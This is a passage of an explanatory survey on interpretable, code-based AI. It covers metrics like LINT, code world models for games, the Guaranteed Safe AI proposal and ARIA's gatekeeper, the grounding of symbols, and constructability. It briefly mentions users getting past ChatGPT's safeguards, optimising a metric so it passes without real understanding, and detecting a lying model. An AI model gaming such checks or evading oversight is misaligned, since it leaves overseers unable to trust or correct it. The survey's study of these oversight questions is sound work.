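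LINT's correlation with people's ratings was 0.45 for Karel and 0.28 for MicroRTS, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Its correlation with whether people chose the right video was only 0.20 and 0.13. Asking GPT-4 how interpretable a program was worked even worse, with correlations between -0.16 and 0.02, so testing the model's explanation of a program was more informative than asking for its opinion.

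The ratings also measure how clear a program seems to a reader, which is weak evidence that the reader can predict what it does. Useless code made people rate the MicroRTS policies as significantly harder to interpret, but the drop in correct video choices was not statistically significant.

The human results matter more to the argument about DSLs than the score does. Other researchers had called such policies interpretable because they were programs in a small language. When Bashir and colleagues tested people with programming experience, fewer than a third could match the TopOff program to its behaviour.

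They did not test programs like the racing controller or the factory scheduler, which combine if-statements with weighted sums. They expect that people with general programming experience could not interpret such programs, though experts might be able to interpret small ones. Verma and colleagues had offered the text of the racing program as evidence that it was readable. The same kind of video test could easily settle this disagreement.

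LINT scores also depend on which language model is used. GPT-4 may contain more knowledge of a game than a beginner has, or fail on mathematics that an engineer finds easy. A stronger model would probably rebuild more programs, which would raise the scores without making the programs any easier for people to understand. Bashir and colleagues warn against optimising for LINT, because the explaining model might then pass on the code without making it understandable.

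### Running time and size

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, use two measures of interpretability that need neither people nor language models. The first is the time a policy takes to choose one action, a proxy for the effort of following a single decision. The second is the policy's size in bytes, a proxy for the effort of reading all of it. These match Lipton's distinction between following one path through a decision tree and reading the whole tree.

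For a fair comparison, the policies have to be in the same language. A network can look fast because its library processes many numbers at once, which a human reader can't do. Kohler and colleagues therefore "unfold" each policy into plain Python with every operation written out. One of their examples drives a car up a hill that is too steep to climb without a run-up. It gives each possible action a value by multiplying the car's position and speed by fixed weights and adding a constant:

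| Action | Weight on position | Weight on speed | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push left | 0.969 | -30.830 | 0.575 |
| Do nothing | -0.205 | 22.592 | -0.63 |
| Push right | -0.763 | 8.237 | 0.054 |

The policy takes the action with the highest value. In the Python code, `s[0]` is the position and `s[1]` is the speed, which is negative when the car rolls left. At position -0.5 and speed 0.02, the three values are about -0.53, -0.08 and 0.60, so the policy pushes right. At speed -0.02 they are 0.71, -0.98 and 0.27, so it pushes left. Both times it pushes the way the car is already rolling, which is how a child gains height on a swing.

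Kohler and colleagues produced about 40,000 small policies by imitating trained networks in control tasks, robot simulations and Atari games. The policies took four forms: linear formulas, ordinary decision trees, trees whose questions contain formulas, and small networks. Without unfolding, policies of the same form nearly always received similar values, regardless of how many parameters they had. After unfolding, the two measures, time and size in bytes, disagreed. Decision trees did better than networks on time, but a network could be smaller than a tree with a similar number of parameters.

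No form of policy offered the best balance of simplicity and performance on every task. A small network did best at landing a simulated spacecraft, and a tree did best at the game Pong. Some of the small policies could play Pong, where the input is 20 numbers, but none could play Seaquest, where it is 180.

They validate the measures partly by showing that the results agree with older user studies, which found decision trees easier to understand than models built from equations. They did not ask anyone to read the new policies. Both measures can also miss what readers need. Replacing all the coefficients in the car's policy with arbitrary numbers of the same length would hardly change its time or size, but would leave no sensible strategy to discover. Replacing `s[0]` with `position` and `s[1]` with `velocity` would make the program 24 bytes longer and so count against it, although Muggleton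 and colleagues found that familiar names help readers.

### Which audit tasks people have attempted

The most direct evidence is about how well people can predict what a model will do. A small explicit model helped when students applied Metagol's rules to new cases and when online workers guessed the output of a two-term formula. When programmers matched policies to videos, there were large differences between programs in the same DSL.

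The price experiments come closest to testing whether people can find faults, and their result is unfavourable to explicit models. But they tested whether people would correct one bad prediction while doing another job. A code reviewer, like someone checking the Arkansas software or the misprinted rule list, usually has the text, some time and an instruction to look for mistakes. None of these experiments on learned models planted an error in a program and asked people to find it.

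None of these experiments asked people to check a property either, such as whether one more previous offence could ever change a "yes" to a "no". A solver can prove properties of Cedar policies, but a person still has to choose the right property to check and understand the result. The experiments on DSLs and general-purpose code are relevant to programmers who maintain software, but none of the experiments on learned models asked participants to edit a model and find out whether it still worked.

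In the price experiments, the "black box" was the same linear formula with its weights hidden, so they tested the effect of revealing a simple secret formula, as Northpointe could do with COMPAS. This is only an indirect comparison with opaque learned models. Testing the argument for DSLs would require a program and a large network that perform equally well, with the best available tools for inspecting each. Both groups of readers would need to have the same fault to find and the same change to make.

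## World models written as code, and what their labels guarantee

Most of the programs described so far make decisions, such as how to steer a car or which machine should run a job. A program can also serve as a world model, which predicts how the world changes in response to actions, and leave the choice of action to a separate search. Many world models are neural networks. If one is a program instead, people can read the assumptions behind a plan, but only if the program's variables stand for what their names suggest.

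### Writing a simulator from a rulebook

Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, had the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro write simulators for ten games, including backgammon, Connect Four and a small form of poker. For each game, they gave it the rules in English and the records of five matches played with random moves. It then wrote a Python program that lists the legal moves in a position, calculates the position after a move, and determines whether the game is over and who has won. They call this program a code world model.

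To find mistakes, they turned every recorded move into tests. Given the position before the move, the program had to produce the recorded result and the right list of legal moves. Each time a test failed, Gemini received the error message and revised the program, until a version passed every test or the budget of calls to Gemini ran out.

During play, a planner chooses the moves without using Gemini. Before each move, it uses Monte Carlo tree search to run 1,000 simulations of how the game might continue, concentrating on the moves that have led to good results. If a move in Connect Four would let the opponent win on the next turn, the planner can detect this by trying both moves in the simulator. A language model that picks moves directly has to detect the threat without a simulator.

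In games with hidden cards, the planner also has to guess what it can't see. For these games, Gemini wrote another function that proposes hidden cards and earlier events that fit what the player has observed. The planner tries its moves against many of these proposals.

Five of the ten games have no hidden information. In all five, the planner with the written simulator beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its own moves, and played about as well as the same planner with the game's real code. Lehrach and colleagues had invented two of these games, so Gemini could not have memorized a program for them.

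The games with hidden information were harder to simulate:

| Game | Calls to Gemini | Simulator's accuracy in new games |
|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | 4 | 99.8% |
| Quadranto (new) | 6 | 100% |
| Bargaining | 23 | 98.3% |
| Hand of war (new) | 144 | 98.1% |
| Gin rummy | 500 | 74.6% |

The planner beat or matched Gemini in every game except Hand of war. Its success at gin rummy is little evidence that the simulator was accurate, since the simulator was wrong about a quarter of the time. Lehrach and colleagues attribute this success to Gemini being a very weak player, noting that it often forfeited. They think the simulator failed because gin rummy's scoring has several stages that are hard to reconstruct from a few examples.

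Gemini 2.5 Pro is old by late-2026 standards. Its successors should both play better directly and write better simulators, so a new comparison could go either way.

More accurate simulators did not always lead to stronger play. In Hand of war, the planner played better with simulators that Gemini had written without seeing the hidden cards, even though these were less accurate. A 2026 study investigated how much accuracy and playing strength can diverge.

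### A simulator that passed every test and still lost

Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, used a small version of chess that Lehrach and colleagues had invented. Each player has infantry, cavalry and a general on a board of five by five squares, and wins by capturing the other general. Aguilar Martín added a rule for games that reach 100 moves, counting both players' moves, with both generals still alive:

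```
complete rules:    after 100 moves, the player with more pieces wins
incomplete rules:  after 100 moves, the game is a draw
```

This rule decides only 2.5% of games between players who move at random, because most of those games end sooner or finish with equal pieces. It decides about half of the games between competent planners.

A simulator without the rule matched the real game on every move in the test sample, and on at least 98% of the positions examined by the planner using it. That planner played 2,400 games against an identical planner that had the complete rules and scored 40.4%, counting a draw as half a win. When both planners had the complete rules, the score was 49.5%.

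The accuracy figure doesn't reflect the problem because it weights every position equally. The missing rule affects less than 1% of the positions, but they determine who wins.

Aguilar Martín wrote the incomplete simulator for this comparison by hand, so that the missing rule would be the only difference. The same thing happened when GPT-5.4-mini wrote simulators from the incomplete rules. Nine of 20 passed all their tests, but the planner scored only 34.5% with those nine. For each of them, the sample of random games included no game that the missing rule decided. In ten other runs, the sample included such a game, and none of those simulators passed. With the complete rules, all 20 simulators passed and the planner scored 47.1%.

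The expected harm from a rule that is missing from the instructions is:

`expected loss = cost of the missing rule * (1 - r)^N`

Here r is the share of random games that the rule decides, and N is the number of games in the test. The second factor is the probability that none of the test games reveals the rule. With r at 0.0253 and N at 40, it is 0.9747^40, or 36%. Aguilar Martín varied r by changing the move limit. These are the results for 40 test games, assuming that the missing rule costs 12 percentage points:

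| Move limit | Random games decided by the rule | Chance that the test misses it | Expected loss, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10.7% | 1% | 0.1 |
| 80 | 5.6% | 10% | 1.2 |
| 100 | 2.5% | 36% | 4.3 |
| 140 | 0.7% | 77% | 9.2 |

Five random games, the number Lehrach and colleagues used, would miss the 100-move rule 88% of the time. Reducing this to 1% would take about 180 games. This was less of a problem for their method because they gave Gemini the complete rules, and it did not need to discover any from the examples.

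More test games can reveal an error, but they did not help the language models fix it. Neither GPT-5.4 nor GPT-5.4-mini worked out the missing rule when Aguilar Martín gave them 54 real examples of it and up to 12 rounds of revision. In another experiment, the error messages showed the correct winner beside the simulator's answer. All 12 simulators still lacked the rule, though nine got almost everything else right. When the English instructions stated the rule, the model included it in its first draft. Newer models may be better at inferring rules from examples, but no model can learn a rule from a sample that contains no evidence of it.

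This kind of fault is easy for a human reader to find. Anyone who knows the 100-move rule can search the simulator's code for it and see that it is missing, which is partly how Aguilar Martín decided whether a model had learned it. A neural network trained to simulate the game would have no line of code to check. But a reader who had only the incomplete rulebook would miss the fault, because the program matches that rulebook perfectly.

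Tests based on skilled play can also help expose faults. In Beacon, a game that Aguilar Martín designed for the purpose, a faulty function for inferring hidden information gave the right answer in all 8,156 checks from 2,000 random games, but the planner that used it lost every game. Replacing one of the random games with a game played by a competent planner exposed the fault.

Random tests are sometimes reliable. On several small games with complete rules, Aguilar Martín found no simulator that passed the tests but was noticeably wrong in the positions its planner visited. For noughts and crosses, a computer checked all 5,478 reachable positions and found no error that could affect play.

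### A safety case built on a world model

Testers can compare a game simulator with the real game, but nobody has a complete rulebook for a power grid or a hospital. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) still propose basing the safety of powerful AI systems on world models. They argue that testing an AI system directly can find failures but can't rule them out. ChatGPT's developers evaluated it for months, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release.

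The proposal has three components. A world model describes how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification in that world model. If a full proof isn't feasible, the verifier may instead put an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

The world model is necessary because a proof about a controller alone covers only its outputs. The proof about the racing-car program, for example, could not show that the car would stay on the road. The AI system itself can remain opaque as long as the verifier can prove things about it, but people need to understand the model of its surroundings.

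Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data and the system's design |
| 1 | A trained simulator that is a black box |
| 2 | A learned system that generates models of cause and effect, which people test against models made by scientists |
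| 3 | One or more models of cause and effect, possibly written with the help of machine learning, that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None, because the safety specification covers every possible world |

One way to build such a model is to have language models write probabilistic programs, which include chance events. Dalrymple and colleagues place this approach at Level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit the result. They expect the programs to be fairly readable if the language models learned from human-written code, and consider accuracy the main difficulty.

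Level 3 therefore depends on whether experts can find the mistakes in a large program that someone else or an AI wrote. The reading experiments in the previous section provide little evidence about this.

Small errors in a world model can also add up. Suppose the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε (epsilon) at each step. If a verifier proves that a system is safe for n steps in the model, the system is safe in reality with a probability of at least:

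`(1 - ε)^n`

A proof that covers 1,000 steps guarantees only a 37% chance of safety if ε is 0.1%, and a 90% chance if ε is 0.01%. As the 100-move rule shows, ε is hard to estimate because a model may be almost always right in ordinary situations and wrong in the rare ones that a capable planner seeks out.

Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately enough by saying that a world model can include its own uncertainty. For human behaviour, it could list a range of possible actions instead of predicting one, and the verifier would have to prove that the system is safe for all of them. For instance, a proof about a self-driving car might have to hold whether a pedestrian stops, walks or runs. This protects against a wrong prediction, but as the range grows, fewer of the car's useful actions can be proved safe.

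They also point out that every method of making AI safe relies on some beliefs about the world, and that a world model makes these explicit. Critics can then challenge a specific line, which is a good reason to prefer a written model to hidden assumptions, although writing an assumption down doesn't make it more likely to be true.

### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into developing this idea, according to ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*. The original plan, which Dalrymple (2024) set out in *Safeguarded AI*, was to build a "gatekeeper" that would work as follows:

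1. Experts and AI systems together write a mathematical model of, say, a power grid, along with a safety specification. People review every change.
2. An AI system searches for a proof that a separate AI controller meets the specification in that model.
3. A proof checker, which is itself formally verified, checks the proof. The operator uses the controller only if the proof is valid.

In one of Dalrymple's examples, the specification limits the probability that the controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. In simplified notation:

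```
P(harmed(person) if the AI acts
  and not harmed(person) if it does nothing) < 0.0001
```

Dalrymple wanted the modelling language to be "both human-understandable and amenable to formal methods". Cedar is both, but it only covers permissions, and a single small vocabulary can't describe both epidemics and electricity. The plan was therefore to create a common framework for building and connecting models of different fields. A lockdown in an epidemic model could then change the demand for power in a grid model.

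Dalrymple hoped to show by the end of the programme that such a system could outperform existing methods in at least one field, such as balancing a power grid or managing a supply chain. Full deployment in that field had to be worth billions of pounds.

In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed specialised AI systems for this work. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general-purpose models were improving faster than expected and would soon have many of the necessary abilities. Nora Ammann, who later replaced Dalrymple as director, reports in the second version of *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026) that ARIA moved £18 million from the cancelled work to tools for modelling and verification. She also considers a timely international agreement to use gatekeepers less likely than before.

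ARIA also dropped a planned round of funding for applications that control physical processes, and made cybersecurity its first priority. Existing projects of this kind can still run to their scheduled end. In one of them, a team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists some of the theoretical projects as closed, others as active, and funding for cybersecurity as open. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

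The new focus should make early success more likely. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration in late 2025 was a formally verified firewall, software that controls the traffic entering and leaving a network. The firewall and its messages already have exact definitions, so the world model can match them much more closely. A proof about a supply chain would also depend on whether a variable called `stock` matches the boxes on the shelves. Success with the firewall would therefore leave the harder part of the original plan largely untested.

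Ammann expects people to concentrate on auditing specifications and assumptions as AI systems take over finding proofs. ARIA is funding tools that would point out unusual cases and hidden assumptions. Ammann also wants software to compare the model with new observations while a system is running, which could reveal that `stock` no longer matched what was on the shelves.

### The sprinkler network without its names

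The proof checker handles `harmed` in Dalrymple's specification like any other symbol, regardless of what a reader thinks it means. A symbol's grounding is the link between the symbol inside a model and the thing in the world it is supposed to stand for. In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022), the AI safety researcher John Wentworth argues that grounding is as hard to check in explicit models as in neural networks.

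His example is a network of causes and effects in the style of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The season affects how often it rains and how often people use a sprinkler. Either one can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. With invented probabilities for a single season, the middle of the network might be:

```
P(rain) = 0.2
P(sprinkler) = 0.3

P(wet | rain and sprinkler)    = 1.0
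P(wet | rain, no sprinkler)    = 0.9
P(wet | no rain, sprinkler)    = 0.8
P(wet | no rain, no sprinkler) = 0
```

The vertical bar means "given", and within the season rain and the sprinkler are independent. There are three ways for the pavement to be wet:

| Rain | Sprinkler | Probability of this combination and a wet pavement |
|---|---|---|
| yes | on | 0.2 × 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.060 |
| yes | off | 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.126 |
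| no | on | 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.192 |

These add up to 0.378. Someone who sees a wet pavement should put the probability of rain at (0.060 + 0.126)/0.378, or 49%. If they then notice that the sprinkler is on, that probability falls to 0.060/(0.060 + 0.192), or 24%, because the sprinkler already explains the water. The network can also predict the effect of an action. Turning the sprinkler on makes the probability of a wet pavement 0.2 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 0.8, or 84%.

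All of this matches common sense, which makes the model look easy to interpret. Wentworth then replaces the names with random strings:

```
P(qx7) = 0.2
P(m2v) = 0.3

P(k9t | qx7 and m2v)       = 1.0
P(k9t | qx7, not m2v)      = 0.9
P(k9t | not qx7, m2v)      = 0.8
P(k9t | not qx7, not m2v)  = 0
```

The probability of `qx7` given `k9t` is still 0.186/0.378, or 49%. It still falls to 24% given `m2v` as well, and turning `m2v` on makes the probability of `k9t` 84%, as before, because none of the calculations used the names. Wentworth notes that the same mathematics could describe how room temperature and exercise affect someone's sleep.

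The variable names tell a reader what the model is about, but nothing in the model ensures that they are accurate. Suppose a camera system sets `rain` to "yes" whenever it detects umbrellas. On a hot day when people carry parasols, the network will calculate correctly from a false report of rain. Somebody has to compare the variable with the weather to discover the error. Wentworth says this is the same job as checking whether a neuron that seems to respond to trees does so reliably. He thinks a familiar word can create false confidence, whereas an unlabelled neuron at least makes it obvious that nobody knows what it means.

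The misleading names in Google's scheduling rule and the factory scheduler support this warning. A program can also work well without matching the expected labels. For a simple poker game, GPT-5.4-mini wrote a simulator that stored the second player's card in a different place from the official code. Aguilar Martín reports that this caused half of the checks on what the players could see to fail, yet the planner won exactly as often as it did with the official code.

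Hidden information makes labels harder to test. When Gemini never saw the hidden cards, Lehrach and colleagues could check only whether a proposed history reproduced what the player had observed. A variable called `opponent_hand` could pass this check without matching the cards the opponent held. Lehrach and colleagues suggest the freedom to invent simpler hidden states may explain the better results at Hand of war.

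### Fewer parts, and structure that needs no names

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, agrees with Wentworth's main point but thinks the post's title goes too far. A model that solves a problem with five unnamed parameters is clearly easier to interpret than one that needs 5,000, although nobody can understand a model with a trillion or a quadrillion. Byrnes suggests a title saying instead that systems based on logic and probability can be "giant inscrutable messes too".

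The renamed sprinkler network supports Byrnes. If a reader knows that its three symbols stand for rain, the sprinkler and the wet pavement in some order, there are six ways to match them. The structure shows that `k9t` is the effect of the other two, which leaves two possibilities, and a month of weather records would probably settle the question. With 20 symbols there would be more than two billion billion ways, although structure would again rule out many.

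The size of a realistic world model is therefore crucial. Byrnes expects a probabilistic model with general intelligence to contain billions of unnamed parts learned from data. Another comment under the post argues that a model can be much smaller than a neural network only if people already understand the process well or the data are too noisy to support more detail. The game simulators meet the first condition because people invented the rules and could write them down, and data on reoffending may be noisy enough to meet the second.

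David Krueger, who favours engineering understandable systems over reverse-engineering opaque ones, gave a different reply in the discussion of his *Cars and Elephants* (2022). He argued that interpretability also involves finding out how a system uses its concepts, and that Wentworth's objection doesn't apply to this. Symbolic methods can enforce useful structure, such as modularity (dividing a system into parts with limited connections between them).

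People can check this kind of structure without knowing what the names mean. In the renamed network, turning `m2v` on can't change `qx7`. In a large program, a computer might prove that the decision-making code never reads a variable called `z4p`. A typical neural network has no such separation by default, because most of its inputs can affect most of its later calculations.

Wentworth replied that structure has limited value if nobody knows what the symbols passed between the parts mean. Unless `z4p` records race and no other variable reveals it, the proof about `z4p` doesn't show that a lending program ignores race. Both have a point, since structure reduces the number of symbols whose meaning people have to check, but people still have to check the rest.

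Wentworth supports using neural networks to connect symbols to the world, with readable reasoning on top, but believes people would have to interpret the networks to be sure of the connection. Krueger thinks experiments, or a better theory of how to train such networks, could also give people confidence in it.

Experiments may be enough to check the label `rain`, because an engineer can define it as more than a millimetre of water in a gauge and compare the variable with the gauge every day, but no instrument measures harm. Dalrymple and colleagues grade safety specifications by level, and one level combines a logical formula with neural networks that link human concepts to physical situations. An expert could read every line of that formula without learning which situations the networks would classify as harmful.

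## Proposals to build general AI from readable code

Some researchers want a powerful AI system to be readable itself, while Dalrymple and colleagues would let it stay opaque as long as people understand the model of its surroundings. In *Constructability*, a 2024 post from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, Segerie and Gédéon propose that language models write an AI as ordinary code, one reviewed change at a time. Critics doubt that code can hold everything a general AI needs to know, or that people could check such code if it existed.

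### AI by pull request

When a neural network makes a mistake in training, an algorithm slightly adjusts its weights. In constructability, a language model edits a program instead. Each edit is a pull request, a proposed change that others review before it becomes part of the program. The process would go roughly like this:

1. Engineers or language models write a simple first program.
2. The program runs in a simulation, which reveals its failures.
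3. A language model proposes a change that fixes a failure or adds a feature.
4. Automatic tests, other language models and people check the change.
5. After many rounds, people audit the whole program and release it. It learns nothing further.

AlphaEvolve edits programs in a similar loop, but keeps changes because they score well, not because a reviewer understands them.

The language model that writes the code would be powerful and opaque, so Segerie and Gédéon want to confine it to a laboratory and release only the audited program. They also want an international agreement that keeps all powerful AIs in laboratories, but admit that it looks very unstable.

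Segerie and Gédéon propose combining narrow programs rather than writing one that can do everything. A household robot, for example, might combine a program for washing dishes with another for walking the dog. Small neural networks would handle the parts that are too hard to write in plain code. Dalrymple's Safeguarded AI programme also favours narrow systems but asks for mathematical guarantees, while Segerie and Gédéon ask only for code that people can read.

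### A flower recogniser made of parts

To try their idea on images, a hard test for readable programs, Segerie and Gédéon built a recogniser for one class of photographs, mostly daisies, in the ImageNet collection. They divided the flower into parts:

```
flower      = flower head, leaf, stem
flower head = petal, disk
```

Photographs were cut into segments, the segments were sorted by hand, and a small network was trained to recognise each part against a black background. A further network learned to recognise flower heads using only the outputs of the detectors for petals and for the disk, which is the centre of the flower. Another network combined the flower head, leaf and stem.

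| Detector | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Leaf | 960 | about 90% |
| Stem | 960 | about 90% |
| Flower head | 25 | 85% |
| Whole flower, from its parts | 25 | 76% |
| One network trained end to end | 1,000 | 92% |

Guessing would be right half the time. The assembled recogniser made three times as many mistakes as the single network. It was also larger, since the first four rows total 1,970 parameters even without the petal and disk detectors.

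Segerie and Gédéon replaced the petal detector with one trained separately on slightly different data, and accuracy barely changed. An engineer who found a fault in one part might therefore be able to replace it without retraining the rest.

But the parts did not always do what their names suggest. The project's code repository, joy-void-joy's *Alexplainable*, reports that a disk detector responded to the wrong areas when it was given a whole photograph, and that pictures generated to show what activates the detectors were mostly uninterpretable. In the discussion under the project's funding request (Manifund's *Investigating constructability as a safer approach to machine-learning*), Gédéon explains that the network above a detector can adapt to it even if the detector has learned the wrong task. Good overall accuracy therefore doesn't show that `petal` detects petals, which is another instance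 of the grounding problem.

The list of parts may also become too long to manage. When the language model Claude drew up a list from ten varied photographs, the list grew in proportion to the number of photographs. A reader can follow the diagram of parts, but each part is still a neural network. The plan was to turn the parts into plain code in a later step.

### Stockfish before and after 2020

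The chess program Stockfish is stronger evidence that a readable program can keep improving. Between versions 1.0 and 10, its rating rose from 2748 to 3528, while its code stayed at about 14,000 lines. A 780-point lead means the later version should score about 99% against the earlier one. Stockfish's developers tested proposed changes automatically by having the program play thousands of games.

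The chess engine Stockfish searches through possible moves and evaluates the positions they lead to. Until 2020, it evaluated them with a formula whose terms represented chess concepts. Experts chose the concepts, but test games helped set the terms' values, so a reader could see what each term was for without knowing why it had a particular value.

In August 2020, Stockfish's developers added a small neural network that could evaluate positions in place of the formula. *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports that in a test of 60,000 games, the version with the network scored 63% against the version with the formula, a gain of about 93 Elo points.

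Stockfish's developers kept the old formula for five more releases, partly in the hope that it would give them ideas for new network inputs or search improvements. That didn't happen, and they deleted it in July 2023. In their explanation, reprinted in *Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux* (2023), they called the formula "probably the best of its class". It made up about a quarter of the code, and removing it lowered the program's rating by about two points. Stockfish 16.1 was the first release without it. Segerie and Gédéon cited the program after the formula had been removed, though they do note that it has used deep learning since 2020.

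Stockfish's search is still ordinary code, and developers still improve it. Stockfish 18 gained up to 46 points over version 17 through changes to both the search and the neural network. The network learned from more than 100 billion positions, but developers also gave it new inputs that mark threatened pieces, a concept familiar to any chess player. Stockfish therefore supports the hybrid version of constructability better than the fully readable version, because a learned evaluation made the best handwritten one almost worthless even in chess, whose rules fit on a few pages.

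### Does general ability need large networks?

Segerie and Gédéon's central open question is whether non-connectionist systems can scale, which they call "non-connectionism scalability". A connectionist system, such as a neural network, stores what it has learned in the connections between many simple units. Nobody knows whether a system with separate, readable parts could beat AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing network, at Go, or generate text as well as GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

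They are optimistic because they think people have hardly tried to build general AI from readable code, since programmers are slow. By their figures, Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, took 15 people five years, or about 75 person-years, which they round up to 100. They put Google's entire codebase at about 600,000 person-years. A forecast they quote suggests that an AI company in 2030 could run enough copies of its model to do 1.8 million years of work.

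They also estimate that the program might be about 100 million lines long, which they say is the size of macOS. Someone who learned a new concept every minute for 20 years would learn about 10 million concepts, and they allow ten lines of code for each. The ten-line figure is the weak step, because the leaf detector alone needed 960 parameters and nobody has yet written it as code.

The best-known objection to these proposals is the "bitter lesson", that general methods using a lot of computing power tend to beat methods built on human knowledge. Segerie and Gédéon reply that the lesson requires computation and search, not neural networks, and that language models could use both to write code. However, the chess engine Stockfish had search and ample computing power for testing, and learning still improved it.

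Judging by its public pages, the project did not get past a prototype. Gédéon and Segerie hoped to extend it to five random classes of images and then to a language model for code. Manifund lists the request as "Not funded", with $0 raised. One supporter wrote that fully plain-coded approaches would very likely be a dead end for the kinds of AI people worry about most, and was more interested in replacing one large model with several smaller ones. Gédéon predicted that the first splits would reduce performance the most, and the supporter agreed. A seminar listing posted in February 2026 links to a recorded talk by both researchers.

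### Coding agents that learn by editing

Other researchers have since tried a similar method, usually to get better programs rather than to improve safety. Weng (2026) calls it heuristic learning in *Learning Beyond Gradients*. A coding agent runs a program, studies its failures and edits it, without training a neural network. In the Atari game Breakout, the agent raised the program's score from 387 to a perfect 864, according to the notes in *Heuristic Learning*. Across 57 Atari games, the programs performed close to the level of networks trained with a standard method.

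The Breakout program started simple but grew to include detectors for the ball and paddle, a prediction of where the ball would land, a check for getting stuck in a loop, and its own tests and logs.

The largest test so far is *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* by Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026). It used 12 games from past programming competitions at Tsinghua University and 1,920 programs that people had submitted. Seven AI models each wrote a program for every game and improved it using a limited number of matches. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, ranked above every human program in six games. No model came first in the other six.

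The edits look much like what Segerie and Gédéon had in mind. In Dorado, two players send heroes to mine gold and attack each other's bases. Sending several heroes to one mine produces no more gold than sending the best of them. The model GLM-5.3 had included a penalty for this in its program, and raising it from 2,000 to 5,000 moved the program from 29th place to 18th. Later the model concentrated upgrades on two heroes, and the program rose from 14th to 3rd. Two other changes dropped it to 43rd and 46th, so the model went back to its best version. It chose which edits to keep based on match results rather than human review. A reader can see the purpose of the penalty, but only trial and error supports the figure of 5,000.

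Models did worse in games with longer rules. They came first in five of the six games with the shortest rule descriptions and one of the six with the longest. However, Yang and colleagues warn that rule length doesn't capture how hard a game is to play well. Go has shorter rules than any of the 12 games by the same measure, yet programmers could not master it without deep learning.

These results show progress. In March 2026, Lou and colleagues restricted their code-only players to one-player games because writing a complete player for two-player games was much harder. But the opponents in the Tsinghua games were human-written programs, so beating them doesn't show whether code can match a large network.

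An AI that writes code also does not necessarily write readable code. In *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents* (2026), researchers had an agent write programs to control fluid flow. They banned neural networks from the programs so that people could inspect them, noting that the agent could otherwise have written one. Anyone using constructability would need a similar rule, and would have to decide how large a table of unexplained numbers can be and still count as code.

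### Krueger's car and elephant

Krueger's *Cars and Elephants* offers a more general reason to build AI from understood parts. It is a conditional argument against relying on reverse engineering, which means working out how a trained network functions:

1. If people can fully understand a highly capable network, its abilities must rest on simple principles that people can recognise.
2. If such principles exist, engineers should find it at least as easy to build them into a system as to extract them from a network.
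3. So if full understanding is possible, building from understood parts is probably the better route to a safe and competitive system.

Krueger compares the choice between readable code and learned networks to wanting a safe vehicle and having a broken car and a healthy elephant. He thinks repairing the car seems more sensible than studying the elephant until its behaviour is predictable. He also doubts that people will be able to understand capable networks in simple terms, so his argument does not show that readable general AI is possible.

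Neel Nanda, who studies the insides of neural networks, disputes the second premise. Researchers might be able to trace any behaviour to a few understandable pieces and still be unable to design those pieces themselves. Which pieces form and how they connect may involve many subtle details that training handles better than engineers would. Krueger accepts that recognising a mechanism could be easier than inventing one, but points out that researchers still have to find the mechanism among the network's weights.

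Wentworth objects to the comparison because he thinks existing attempts at readable AI only superficially resemble a working system, so they aren't like a broken car that could be repaired. He says researchers study learned models to discover the principles they would need to build a readable one. Krueger answers that not knowing these principles makes reverse engineering harder too, because people would have to learn them from its tools.

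Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, questions whether full understanding is the right goal. Someone might detect that a model is lying without knowing how it chooses between "is" and "was". If partial understanding is enough, reverse engineering can be useful even when Krueger's condition is false. Krueger agrees that it could provide some warning signs but doubts they would be reliable without a fuller explanation.

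I found no experiment that compares the two routes at the scale under debate. In a follow-up, Krueger himself suggests pursuing both.

### Where the code would keep its facts

In a 2025 comment on Wyeth's *Glass box learners want to be black box*, Byrnes asks whether the source code of any readable AI contains facts such as "tires are usually black". He argues that either answer leads to problems.

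If a general AI's readable code contains facts about the world, it will be enormous, because the world is complicated. Even the fact that bicycle tyres are black has exceptions, since some are white and a muddy tyre looks brown. The Cyc project has spent decades writing common sense as logical rules and has never come close to the general abilities of language models.

If the code doesn't contain such facts, it must define an algorithm that learns them. That algorithm could be short and clear, but so was the one that produced GPT-3, an early large language model that people call opaque because of what it learned.

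Constructability proposes programs that stop learning before release, so they must already contain the facts they need. Segerie and Gédéon accept that these programs would be enormous and hope that AI can write the code and help check it. The list of facts may be manageable for a narrow program. A dishwashing program, for example, needs to know about plates but not most facts about tyres.

### Legg's theorem

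Wyeth supports the size objection with a proof by Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. Legg, in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), considers programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and guess the next symbol. A predictor learns a sequence if, after some point, it never guesses wrong again. The complexity K of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that prints it, and the complexity of a predictor is the length of its shortest version. The theorem is:

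```
if p can learn every sequence with K <= n,
then K(p) > n - c
```

Here c is a constant that doesn't depend on n or p. In other words, a predictor that can learn all sequences up to a given complexity must itself be about that complex.

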